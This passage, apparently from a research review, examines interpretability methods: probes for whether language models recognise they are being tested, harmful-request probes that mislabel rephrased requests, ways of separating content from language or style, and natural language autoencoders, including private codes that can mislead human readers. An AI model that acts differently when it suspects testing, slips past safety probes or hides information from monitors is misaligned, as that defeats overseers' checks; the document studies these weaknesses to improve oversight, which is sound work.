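Noël also tested how high a direction can score if it contains no information about evaluation. He started with the questions behind Manek's directions, which have the same form as those of Nguyen and colleagues. For each question i, let aᵢ be the hidden state with one answer and bᵢ the state with the other. The real direction and the control direction are

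real = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)

control = average of sᵢ·(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The random signs make whatever the differences have in common largely cancel. With 204 questions, a part that is the same in every difference typically shrinks to 1/√204, or about 7% of its size. The questions, the model and the choice of layer all stay the same, so the control adapts Hewitt and Liang's idea to a direction that involves no training.

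The control directions scored between 70% and 116% of Manek's published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout. Noël tested four models with two prompt layouts and counted a published score as clearly better if it was at least two standard deviations above the average control. One model passed with one layout and two others passed with the other, but none passed with both.

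A meaningless direction can score this well partly because the method picks the best of many layers and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7. The scoring dataset also makes the task easy. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated tests, while "write" and "me" indicated ordinary requests. When two groups of texts differ this much, their hidden states differ along many directions, so even an arbitrary direction captures part of the difference.

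Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better, but Noël could only partly check it. When he subtracted the score expected from choosing the best layer alone, the correlation between score and model size fell from 0.60 to 0.56. He didn't test control directions on their models. Chaudhary and colleagues had also left out the Qwen family, whose scores didn't rise with size, and found that changing the chat template substantially lowered one model's score.

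### Do larger models rely less on format?

The dependence on format could be a weakness of small models. Devbunova tested a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in Noël's main experiment had 7 billion. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, argue that larger models increasingly work out the purpose of a prompt. They gave six models prompts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them to explain step by step which kind each prompt was. Another language model then sorted the explanations by their main reason.

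| Model | Layout or artificial details | Inferred purpose or recognised benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 60.0% | 37.0% |

The trend is clear, although even the largest models cite surface cues most often. But Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Larger models may also just be better at giving sophisticated reasons. The instructions also included a request for "specific structural or semantic evidence", which encourages comments on layout.

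Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to the model's answer. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in Phi-3 Medium. They interpret the wider spread as a sign that the larger model uses the whole context. But format can be spread over many tokens, and a single word can reveal a prompt's purpose, so this measure doesn't separate format from meaning.

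Their probes don't address the criticism. They built the probes from the same kind of Yes and No questions as Nguyen and colleagues and scored them on the same dataset, without swapping formats or testing a control direction. The scores also look unstable. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.75 at layer 13, 0.44 at layer 14 and 0.72 at layer 15, so the best layer's score may partly reflect luck. Running Devbunova's four sets of prompts on Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium would test the criticism more directly.

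Evidence from larger models partly supports the claimed shift. Before Donnelly and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B, 14% of its HarmBench responses mentioned that someone might be testing its behaviour, although HarmBench requests don't look like exam questions. None of its MMLU responses mentioned this, but 34.5% included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question. A large model can evidently detect both exam-like format and signs that someone might be testing its behaviour.

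In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from pairs of prompts that said either "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator", in models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. The directions separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but the two sets also differed in format. Within one set of test prompts, the score along the direction hardly predicted whether a model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Steering towards evaluation did make such mentions more common in Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models. It may do so simply by activating the concept of an evaluator, much as the vector for banning a word made that word more likely.

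### How to build a fairer probe

These studies suggest a procedure for any probe that is supposed to read content:

1. **Cross the factors.** Collect examples of every combination, such as tests and real requests in both multiple-choice and free form. Use several sources for each combination and keep some entirely for testing, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a source.
2. **Rewrite one thing at a time.** Change the layout of a request without changing its wording or purpose, then change its tone without changing its layout. Check the rewrites by hand for accidental changes, such as the answers that slipped into Devbunova's.
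3. **Test on swapped formats.** Report the result for each combination separately. A probe that reads only format will be right every time on the usual combinations and wrong every time on the swapped ones, which a single average would hide.
4. **Use several framings.** Build the direction with about ten different wordings and report all the scores, especially when comparing models.
5. **Score a control direction.** Randomise the labels or signs and keep everything else the same, including the choice of layer. Then compare the real score with the range of scores from many such controls.

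If a probe works when trained and tested on the same format but fails when tested on a different one, the model may represent the property differently in each format, which would be an interaction in the earlier sense. Or the probe may have learned a different shortcut in each format. Even a probe that passes every check may rely on a feature that nobody thought to vary.

### Bombs and bread

Detectors for harmful requests have the same problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. But a simple classifier based on words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, so the harmful and ordinary requests differ a great deal in wording.

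Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe in Llama-3.1-8B still classified 79% of the changed AdvBench requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to 4%. Alarming vocabulary also triggered the probes, which classified between 40% and 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

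In the rephrasing experiment, Wang and colleagues tested harmless requests in both the usual and a new phrasing, but harmful requests only in the usual phrasing. Their tests on unfamiliar datasets come close to testing rephrased harmful requests, and the probes did very badly in those tests. After training on one set of harmful questions, the probe in Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 7.5% of HarmBench requests and 15% of AdvBench requests.

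Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations mainly capture shallow patterns, but the experiments only show what these probes learned. The probes could fit their training data using phrasing alone, without detecting harmfulness. The harmfulness classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on English, Chinese and Korean also worked on Swahili requests, where familiar words and sentence patterns would have helped little. The hidden states therefore probably contain information about harm that Wang and colleagues' probes didn't use.

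## How far can content be separated out by pairing, averaging, erasing or sparse decomposition?

Isolating content is harder than building a good probe for one property, such as harm, because a content component has to hold everything a text says and nothing about its language, style or format. Researchers have tried to isolate content by comparing translations, averaging them, erasing information about language from hidden states and picking out sparse features. Two mathematical results show what any such method needs.

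### What unlabelled text can't settle

Suppose that every text has one number for content, c, and one for style, s, and that the two are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Someone else could describe the same texts with

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

These two numbers are also independent, with the same normal distribution, so both descriptions fit the texts equally well, even though changing u changes both content and style. We therefore cannot tell which description is right, however much text we have.

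Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Any two or more independent factors can be remapped in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the data look exactly the same. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

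The theorem rules out separation only when no further assumptions are made. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, assume that few features are active at a time. That excludes many remappings, because a mixture like u is active whenever either c or s is. But the sparsest description of a text doesn't necessarily separate meaning from manner.

### What pairs of texts can isolate

Pairs of texts can supply the missing information. Suppose someone writes each text twice, with the same content but a different style:

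x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′)

where f is the process that turns content and style into text. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, define content as whatever never changes between the two versions, and style as whatever may change. They train an encoder g to minimise

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − entropy of g(x)

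To minimize the squared distance, the encoder has to give both versions the same vector, so it drops the style. It also has to keep all the content, because the entropy is largest when the vectors are spread out evenly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the best possible encoder keeps exactly the information in c, even if style depends on content. The proof assumes that f is smooth and reversible, that the vector has as many dimensions as the content, and that every aspect of style changes in some of the pairs. It also assumes continuous variables, so the result is only a guide for text, which is discrete.

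In simulations, the learned vector predicted content almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. Its R² for style was at most 0.07 when content and style were independent and had no internal correlations, and rose to 0.80 when style depended on content. Much of that rise is unavoidable, because content itself then helps predict style. But the R² for style was also 0.37 when only variables of the same kind were correlated, although a vector containing only content would have scored zero.

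Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed with images that what an encoder learns depends on how the pairs are made. Each picture showed one of seven objects, and they trained the encoder on pairs of small crops of the same picture. The resulting vector predicted the background colour perfectly but the object no better than chance. Cropping doesn't change the background colour, so the encoder could match the crops by colour alone. When they also distorted the colours, the vector predicted the object perfectly.

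Translations are the most common pairs in research on language models, and they have the same weakness. A translated list is still a list, a question stays a question, and a cheerful letter usually stays cheerful, so format, speech act and much of the tone count as content under von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition. Real translations also change things that a reader may consider part of the message. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you", and a translator who turns "cur" into *chien* drops the contempt. An encoder trained on such pairs would learn to ignore these differences.

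Training on pairs that differ in language, layout and register all at once would leave less information about those features in the encoder's representation. But someone has to decide which rewrites keep the meaning, so the encoder would learn that person's view of what counts as content.

### Four parts of a hidden state

The equation used earlier for content and manner also shows what these methods do to a hidden state. With language as the manner, it is

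h(content, language) = μ + a(content) + b(language) + g(content, language)

Here μ is the part common to all inputs, a is the content part, b is the language offset and g is the interaction. (This g is unrelated to the encoder above.) By definition, a, b and g each average to zero, so the average of one text's hidden states over all the languages is

μ + a(content)

Subtracting a language's mean does something different. The mean over many texts in one language is μ + b(language), and subtracting it from a hidden state leaves

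a(content) + g(content, language)

| Part | After averaging one text over languages | After subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Common part μ | stays | gone |
| Content a | stays | stays |
| Language offset b | gone | gone |
| Interaction g | gone | stays |

Averaging and subtracting the mean would together leave only a(content), but that is not the same as content free of English. If a model adds a vector for "English" to every hidden state, whatever the input language, that vector is part of μ. It survives averaging, but subtracting the mean removes it.

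An English bias that varies with content is harder to remove. For example, German has two common words for "wall", *Wand* for the wall of a room and *Mauer* for a free-standing or outer wall. A model trained mostly on English might represent both as nearly the same concept, even in German text. This bias is part of a(content). It is the same for every input language, so comparing input languages cannot remove it.

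There is evidence that the content part of a hidden state can depend on the languages a model has learned, even when the input is always English. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes 40 models, some of which learned English plus one of eight other languages. The second language changed how English concepts, such as "wedding dress", related to each other, and on average the differences were largest in the middle layers.

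### Subtracting language means

Libovický and colleagues subtracted each language's mean from multilingual BERT's representations. They expected this to remove information about the language because function words such as "the" recur in almost every sentence and so dominate the mean, while the words that carry most of the meaning vary between sentences and average out. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* assumes that the mean contains no semantic information, which is safe only if the texts in each language cover the same subjects.

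A language's mean representation also contains grammatical information. *Cross-neutralising* (2020) tested probes for grammatical properties of whole languages, such as whether a language marks yes-or-no questions with a particle. Subtracting a language's own mean reduced the probes to chance performance. Subtracting another language's mean also affected them, depending on whether the two languages shared the property. An "offset for Spanish" therefore consists at least partly of properties that other languages also have.

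How much of the difference between translations is a constant offset? Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give figures that help to answer this. They took mathematics problems in 11 languages and recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each problem and pair of languages, they calculated the difference v between the two states. They then measured how much of it lay in a "language subspace", a small set of directions U built from the 11 language means:

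share captured = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

If hidden states were the sum of an overall mean, a content offset and a language offset, translations of the same text would differ only by their language offsets. The means of eleven languages differ along at most ten directions, so a ten-dimensional subspace would capture 100% of the differences between translations. On school mathematics problems, this subspace captured only 24% to 45% at the layer where it captured least, which was between halfway and two-thirds of the way through the models. A second subspace, built from the differences between translations of each problem, captured 30% to 46%.

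By this measure, more than half of what translation changes in the middle layers is interaction. Part of the shortfall may be because Punglia and colleagues built the subspaces from different problems, taken from competition mathematics. But even on new competition problems, the second subspace captured only 48% at one middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

The interaction in this calculation includes accidents of wording. If the French translator chose a longer phrase for one problem, the effect counts as interaction, although it has nothing to do with how the model combines French with that meaning. In their study of words and word classes, Houghton and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the examples in half, estimating each part separately in both halves, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Because accidents differ between the halves, they cancel, leaving the real interaction that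 appears in both. Doing the same for translations would take several independently worded texts for each meaning in each language.

The language subspace isn't specific to language either. In two of the four models, the ten directions of greatest variation in the hidden states captured more of the translation differences than the subspace built from language means did. Removing a language subspace from a hidden state can therefore also remove part of the content.

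### Erasing language with LEACE

A more thorough approach is to remove information about which language a text is in until a classifier can no longer detect it. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) did this for 15 languages in 20 rounds, each of which found the directions a linear classifier relied on and removed them.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a single formula. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the hidden state if and only if the mean state is the same for every class. ("Better" refers here to the usual training losses.) To erase language, we therefore only have to make the language means equal. The method changes the states as little as possible on average:

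erased state = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean of all states)

The matrix W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the language means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 11 languages, this removes at most ten directions.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and interactions show why this matters. Take the earlier example state

c·u + s·v + c·s·w

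but let c be +1 for "book" and −1 for "lemon", and s be +1 for French and −1 for German. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean is v for French and −v for German, so LEACE removes v. These states remain:

| | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Book | u + w | u − w |
| Lemon | −u − w | −u + w |

The French and German states now both have a mean of zero, and no straight line separates the two groups. But anyone who knows that the word is "book" can read the language from the sign of w. A small neural network, or the model's own later layers, could do so without being told the word.

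*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of leftover information in practice, though in image models. They applied LEACE to photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes and erasing one attribute in each pair while trying to keep the other. In all four models they tested, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among photographs that matched on the kept one.

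He and colleagues also prove that correlated data force a choice. In terms of topic and language, suppose that 90% of the French texts and 10% of the German texts are legal, and the rest are recipes. Suppose also that we have erased language within each topic, so that all legal texts have mean m₁ and all recipes have mean m₂, whatever their language. The language means are then

French: 0.9 m₁ + 0.1 m₂

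German: 0.1 m₁ + 0.9 m₂

They are equal only if m₁ = m₂, in which case no linear probe can tell legal texts from recipes. So we can't erase language both overall and within each topic without also losing topic. Parallel translations avoid the problem, because each topic then makes up the same share of the texts in every language.

Punglia and colleagues' results also show that erasure may not carry over to new texts. After removing each language subspace from the states for the school problems, they trained new linear classifiers to identify the language, which were more than 99.7% accurate at every layer and setting. By the LEACE theorem, the mean states for the different languages must still have differed on those problems. The remaining differences may well have been small, but a small difference is enough for a classifier if the states vary little in that direction.

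A classifier trained before the removal did much worse in three of the four models, with 24% to 36% accuracy at selected layers. A researcher who ran only this classifier would have concluded that most of the language information was gone.

Punglia and colleagues then had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems while they weakened the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the last eight, to help the model return to the right language. The table shows the original model, the most accurate setting they found with the subspace built from language means, and the setting with the most answers that were both correct and in the problem's language.

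| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate setting often made the model answer in the wrong language. Punglia and colleagues got similar gains by putting the prompt's worked examples into Chinese, without editing any hidden states. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, but almost none of the answers were in the language of the problem. Better reasoning after removing "language" is therefore weak evidence that purer content remains, because the model may have switched to a language it handles better. The 1.6-point gain from removing one direction is more promising, but it was the best of 37 settings, so some of it may be luck.

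Losing the output language matters less when the model doesn't have to generate text. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) removes a language subspace from a chosen layer onwards to produce text embeddings, which are vectors for comparing and searching texts. Removing language information helps a search engine match a Thai question to an English page, even if some of it remains detectable.

### Keeping the sparse features that languages share

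Dumas and colleagues averaged whole hidden states across languages, whereas O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) averaged SAE features in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their texts described classes from 16 ontologies (formal descriptions of a field) about academic conferences. For example, the class "Author" is described in one text as a kind of person who writes contributions.

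They machine-translated each English description into French and Chinese, ran all the versions through Gemma 2 2B, and recorded which SAE features were active. They then combined the English features with those of one translation, averaging the values of features active in both and dropping the rest. To test the combined features, they checked whether classes that experts had matched across ontologies, such as the "Author" classes in two ontologies, had more similar features than unmatched classes. The table shows the correlation between similarity and the experts' matches, averaged over layers.

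| Features used | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| English and French | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| English and Chinese | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Combining languages helped in all four cases, though only slightly for long descriptions in English and French. (The paper's text reports a decrease for long Chinese descriptions, which contradicts these figures.) But O'Reilly and colleagues didn't try combining two English paraphrases. That would also remove features tied to particular words, so some of the gain may not come from using different languages.

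The surviving features don't look much like concepts. For "Author", only three features were active in both English and Chinese, and automatic labels link them to the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". The labels may be wrong, as automatic labels often are, but the features could also be responding to the layout of the descriptions, which was much the same in every language. Keeping what languages share preserves μ as well as a(content), and a feature that is active for every description doesn't distinguish authors from other concepts.

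The corpus was also small, with only 174 matched pairs of classes, and the machine translations were sometimes garbled. O'Reilly and colleagues call for further tests.

### Features for a single language

The opposite approach is to find the features that belong to one language and remove them. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used parallel sentences in ten languages and scored each feature by

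ν = mean activation in one language − average of its mean activations in the other nine

One feature in Gemma 2 2B had a mean activation of 16.5 in Chinese, 4.7 in Japanese, 2.5 in Korean and 2.0 or less in the other seven languages. Its ν for Chinese was about 15.4. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

These features respond to context as well as to individual words. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. The effect was stronger for French, which is closer to Spanish.

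They then removed each language's top two features from the hidden states as the model read text. The model's predictions became much worse in that language and changed little in the others. In some layers, removing both French features together worsened predictions in French more than the two separate removals combined. But the separation was incomplete, because in six layers the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing it worsened predictions in Spanish as well.

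This shows that the model needs these features to process a particular language, but not that everything left after their removal is content. Qian and Scherrer found that the features of one dictionary didn't capture a signal that switched the output to English. Deng and colleagues left English out of their main analysis because models often treat it differently, so they didn't test the language that matters most here. Their score, ν, would also miss a general English bias, because a feature with an activation of 10 in every language, including English, has a ν of zero.

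Steering Vector Dissection also uses SAEs to split a steering vector into separate components, but this does not produce a content component for every text.

### Training separate encoders for content and style

If a model's hidden states don't separate content from style, researchers can train new networks to do it. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, wanted to know which features of a text affect an outcome, such as how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. An instructor can change the wording but not the subject, so they needed to separate the two. They split a text's embedding into a content vector and a style vector, using three main training penalties:

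- The reconstruction penalty is low when a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from the two vectors.
- The content penalty is low when texts with the same content have similar content vectors.
- The style penalty is low when texts with the same style have similar style vectors.

They prove that if content and style are independent and all three penalties are zero, the vectors separate the two perfectly. Without the reconstruction penalty, the networks could reduce the other two penalties to zero by discarding all information.

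The method worked on artificial reviews such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious", where content meant food or drink and style meant praise or criticism. From the content vector, classifiers predicted food or drink with 100% accuracy but praise or criticism with only 53%, which is close to chance. From the style vector, they predicted praise or criticism with 100% accuracy but food or drink with only 52%, also close to chance.

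The method failed on 20,000 real news headlines. To get training pairs, Wibisono and Wang had Llama 3.1 8B write two new versions of each headline. One kept the content and changed the style, while the other kept the grammatical skeleton but was about university life. Reconstruction worked well, but what the method separated out as "style" was mostly the grammatical skeleton. When they tried to rewrite a headline about a court ruling on New York's district boundaries in the style of one about the Dutch prime minister, the result was "'Nodes' NYC courting's become last of state district judges."

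We would expect this from von Kügelgen and colleagues' theory. The pairs that supposedly shared a style shared only a skeleton, so training did not teach the encoder about sensationalism, irony or formality. The content pairs had faults too. One original headline said that Whoopi Goldberg had told "racist fantasy fans" to get a job, but the rewrite called them fans of "racist fantasy", which makes the books racist rather than the people. An encoder trained to give both headlines the same content vector learns to ignore that difference in meaning.

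Wibisono and Wang did better with short restaurant reviews that Llama had written to a fixed pattern. When they changed the style of ten reviews in 100 ways each, the reviews generally stayed positive or negative as before. In one of the exceptions, a review praising an "exquisite" chicken dish was given the style of a complaint about stale cardboard, and the new version described the chicken as tasting like "perfectly stale butter".

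### Embeddings built to ignore content

The reverse approach is to build vectors that capture how a text is written and ignore what it says. *IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained such embeddings for Spanish and Arabic on Reddit comments. The training makes embeddings most similar for sentences from the same comment, then for those from the same author, the same regional community and finally different communities. The embeddings were also trained to predict dialect features, which a language model had labelled in some of the sentences.

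To check their embeddings for content, Kantharuban and colleagues measured how closely sentence similarity in them tracked similarity in a standard embedding of meaning. The correlation was 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic. They consider a small correlation unavoidable because, for example, a double negative can only occur in a sentence that denies something.

But a low correlation doesn't show that the content is gone, because similarity combines all of a vector's dimensions and a probe can find content in just a few of them. When Wibisono and Wang ran probes on two earlier style embeddings, the probes could tell food from drink in the artificial reviews with 96% and 97% accuracy.

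The embedding that gave 97% was apparently StyleDistance, which does well in a benchmark designed to detect this fault. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets in seven languages. In one kind of task, a model has to match texts by style, sometimes with an extra text on the same topic to mislead it. StyleDistance scored 44 out of 100, the highest of the main models, while LUAR-CRUD, an embedding trained to recognise authors, scored 20. Even the best of the main models on this task therefore contains enough content to identify what a review is about.

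The order reversed when the models had to find other texts by the same author, with LUAR-CRUD scoring 78 and StyleDistance 50. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that embeddings like LUAR-CRUD may benefit from mixing content with style, presumably because each person tends to write about the same topics. They also say that content and style may not be completely distinct. In that case, no embedding could score perfectly on both tasks.

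### A test for a content component

Anyone who claims to have found a component of pure content should be able to show that it predicts a text's meaning, that it doesn't predict the text's language, style or format, and that moving it from one text to another has the same effect in every language, style and format.

Like a fair probe, the test needs texts that combine every meaning with every language, style and format. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) provides part of this, with 40 meanings, such as "hot", in five languages and six sentences for each meaning in each language. Two of the six are exact translations and four are worded independently, so a researcher could also separate real interactions from accidents of wording. Versions in different styles and formats would still have to be added.

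To test whether the component carries meaning, researchers could train a probe on it using English prose and then apply the probe to Arabic lists, for example. To test whether it still carries language, style or format, they should train new probes on the extracted component, including nonlinear ones, and test them on new texts. They should also run these probes separately on each group of texts that share a meaning, because a probe can still detect language within a group after LEACE has hidden it across the full dataset.

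The causal part requires swapping. A researcher would replace the component for "lemon" with the one for "book", leave the rest of the hidden state alone, and measure

effect = change in log(probability of the word for "book" / probability of the word for "lemon")

The effect could be smaller in Swahili just because the model writes Swahili poorly, so the researcher should compare it with the effect of swapping the whole hidden state. Suppose swapping the component has an effect of 6 in a French sentence and 2 in a Swahili JSON request, while swapping the whole state has effects of 8 and 2.7. The component then accounts for about three-quarters of the effect in both cases. The swap should also leave the answer's language and format unchanged.

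Attempts to separate content from language alone have partly succeeded. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies attention heads in Llama-2-7B that seem to copy a word's meaning regardless of its spelling. Moving their outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed the concept in the answer but not its language. However, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that adding vectors for concepts shared by two languages had limited effects in Qwen3-4B. The effects varied with the language pair and with how the words split into tokens, so a component that behaved this way would not count as separated content.

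The test should also include meanings that English doesn't distinguish. A component that treats German *Wand* and *Mauer* (both "wall" in English) as the same concept could pass the rest of the test and still be built around English.

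## Does putting activations into words free their content from English?

A component built around English could miss the difference between the German words *Wand* and *Mauer*, which both translate as "wall". A description of a hidden state in words can be translated into any language, but it may still have this problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe hidden states and another to rebuild the states from the descriptions. Translating the descriptions into French made the rebuilt states only slightly worse. The descriptions evidently work mainly through their meaning, but the result is weak evidence that the hidden states are free of English.

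### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces

loss = average of ‖h − state rebuilt from z‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every hidden state to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

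FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean state‖²

A reconstructor that returned the mean state for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

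### Translating the description into French

Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code that no human reader would notice. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and these drops didn't grow during training. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered it a lot, but compression also removes information.

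Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests without translation on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a cosine similarity rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words | 85% |
| Substitute synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
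| Mask content words | 4% |

The reconstructor needs the content words in a sensible order, so it isn't just matching keywords. The French result is modest evidence that meaning is shared across languages, because a reconstructor trained on English descriptions could use French ones.

However, the translation changes only the language of the description. Suppose a hidden state comes from an English recipe, and the verbaliser writes "English recipe, numbered steps, friendly tone". The French version, "recette en anglais, étapes numérotées, ton amical", gives the reconstructor the same information, so it can still restore the English, the layout and the tone. Any faithful translation has to keep such remarks about language and style, so the test could succeed even if every hidden state depended heavily on English.

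The FVE could also miss an English bias that is the same in every state (part of μ in the earlier notation), because it measures variation around the mean, and the reconstructor can learn to supply the mean without using the description. The 20% to 40% of the variance that the NLAs leave unexplained could also contain a language signal, like the one Qian and Scherrer's sparse features missed.

### Topic, layout and tone in one description

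The descriptions themselves mix content with style and tone. The LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations* examines descriptions of hidden states from Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all had three parts: the kind of document and its subject, a quotation with a comment, and a remark about the last token. One described a "formal English countryside setting" with a "pastoral, humorous tone". About the format, 80% of descriptions from chats began with "Structured", compared with 7% of those from other texts.

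Much of this form comes from the warm start. Claude was prompted to give the features a model would use to predict the next token. The prompt suggested register, genre and sentence structure as well as meaning, and required a final remark about the end of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings, persisted throughout training.

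A remark about tone does not prove that the hidden state contains information about tone, because the verbaliser has learned to make such remarks. Training should favour remarks that help the reconstructor, but it also penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial behaviour. Remarks about layout also caused problems when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, much as layout had skewed the results of probes for evaluation awareness.

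Removing the paragraph about the last token damaged reconstruction far more than removing the other two. This makes the French test harder to interpret, because the most useful part of the description may hardly change if a translator leaves quoted tokens in their original language.

### The right theme with the wrong details

NLA descriptions often include made-up details, which researchers call confabulation. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the start of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser's description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another description correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Anthropic's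 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading descriptions for themes and checking the findings with other methods.

Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes reduced the score by more than 0.05, though the test isn't very sensitive, so the true share may be higher. But linear probes also recovered specific facts from single hidden states only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject, so the hidden states may not have contained many of the details.

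Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. The measure is

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

Another language model served as the judge. It gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B when given NLA descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions helped much more in identifying which conversation a state came from, where gains for Qwen ranged from 58% to 74% across judges.

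These results limit what a description can show about content. A faithful translation must keep the details as well as the theme, so a description with the right dynasty but the wrong king does not capture the text's content.

### Why a good reconstruction can mislead

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify a state, not that the description is correct. Denamganaï proves a related result. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Spanish" where "formal" was correct, and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but human readers would be misled. Translating the description might not expose the swap either, because the reconstructor could also map *espagnol* to "formal".

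Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs with small models trained on artificial stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbaliser put her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction depended on those false words. Large models show less sign of this. Denamganaï found some evidence of a private convention in the Gemma NLA but not in the Qwen one, and the convention didn't explain why the descriptions were so poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

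The starting summaries also affect how plausible an NLA's claims are. Denamganaï cites an NLA that began with deliberately implausible descriptions and reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

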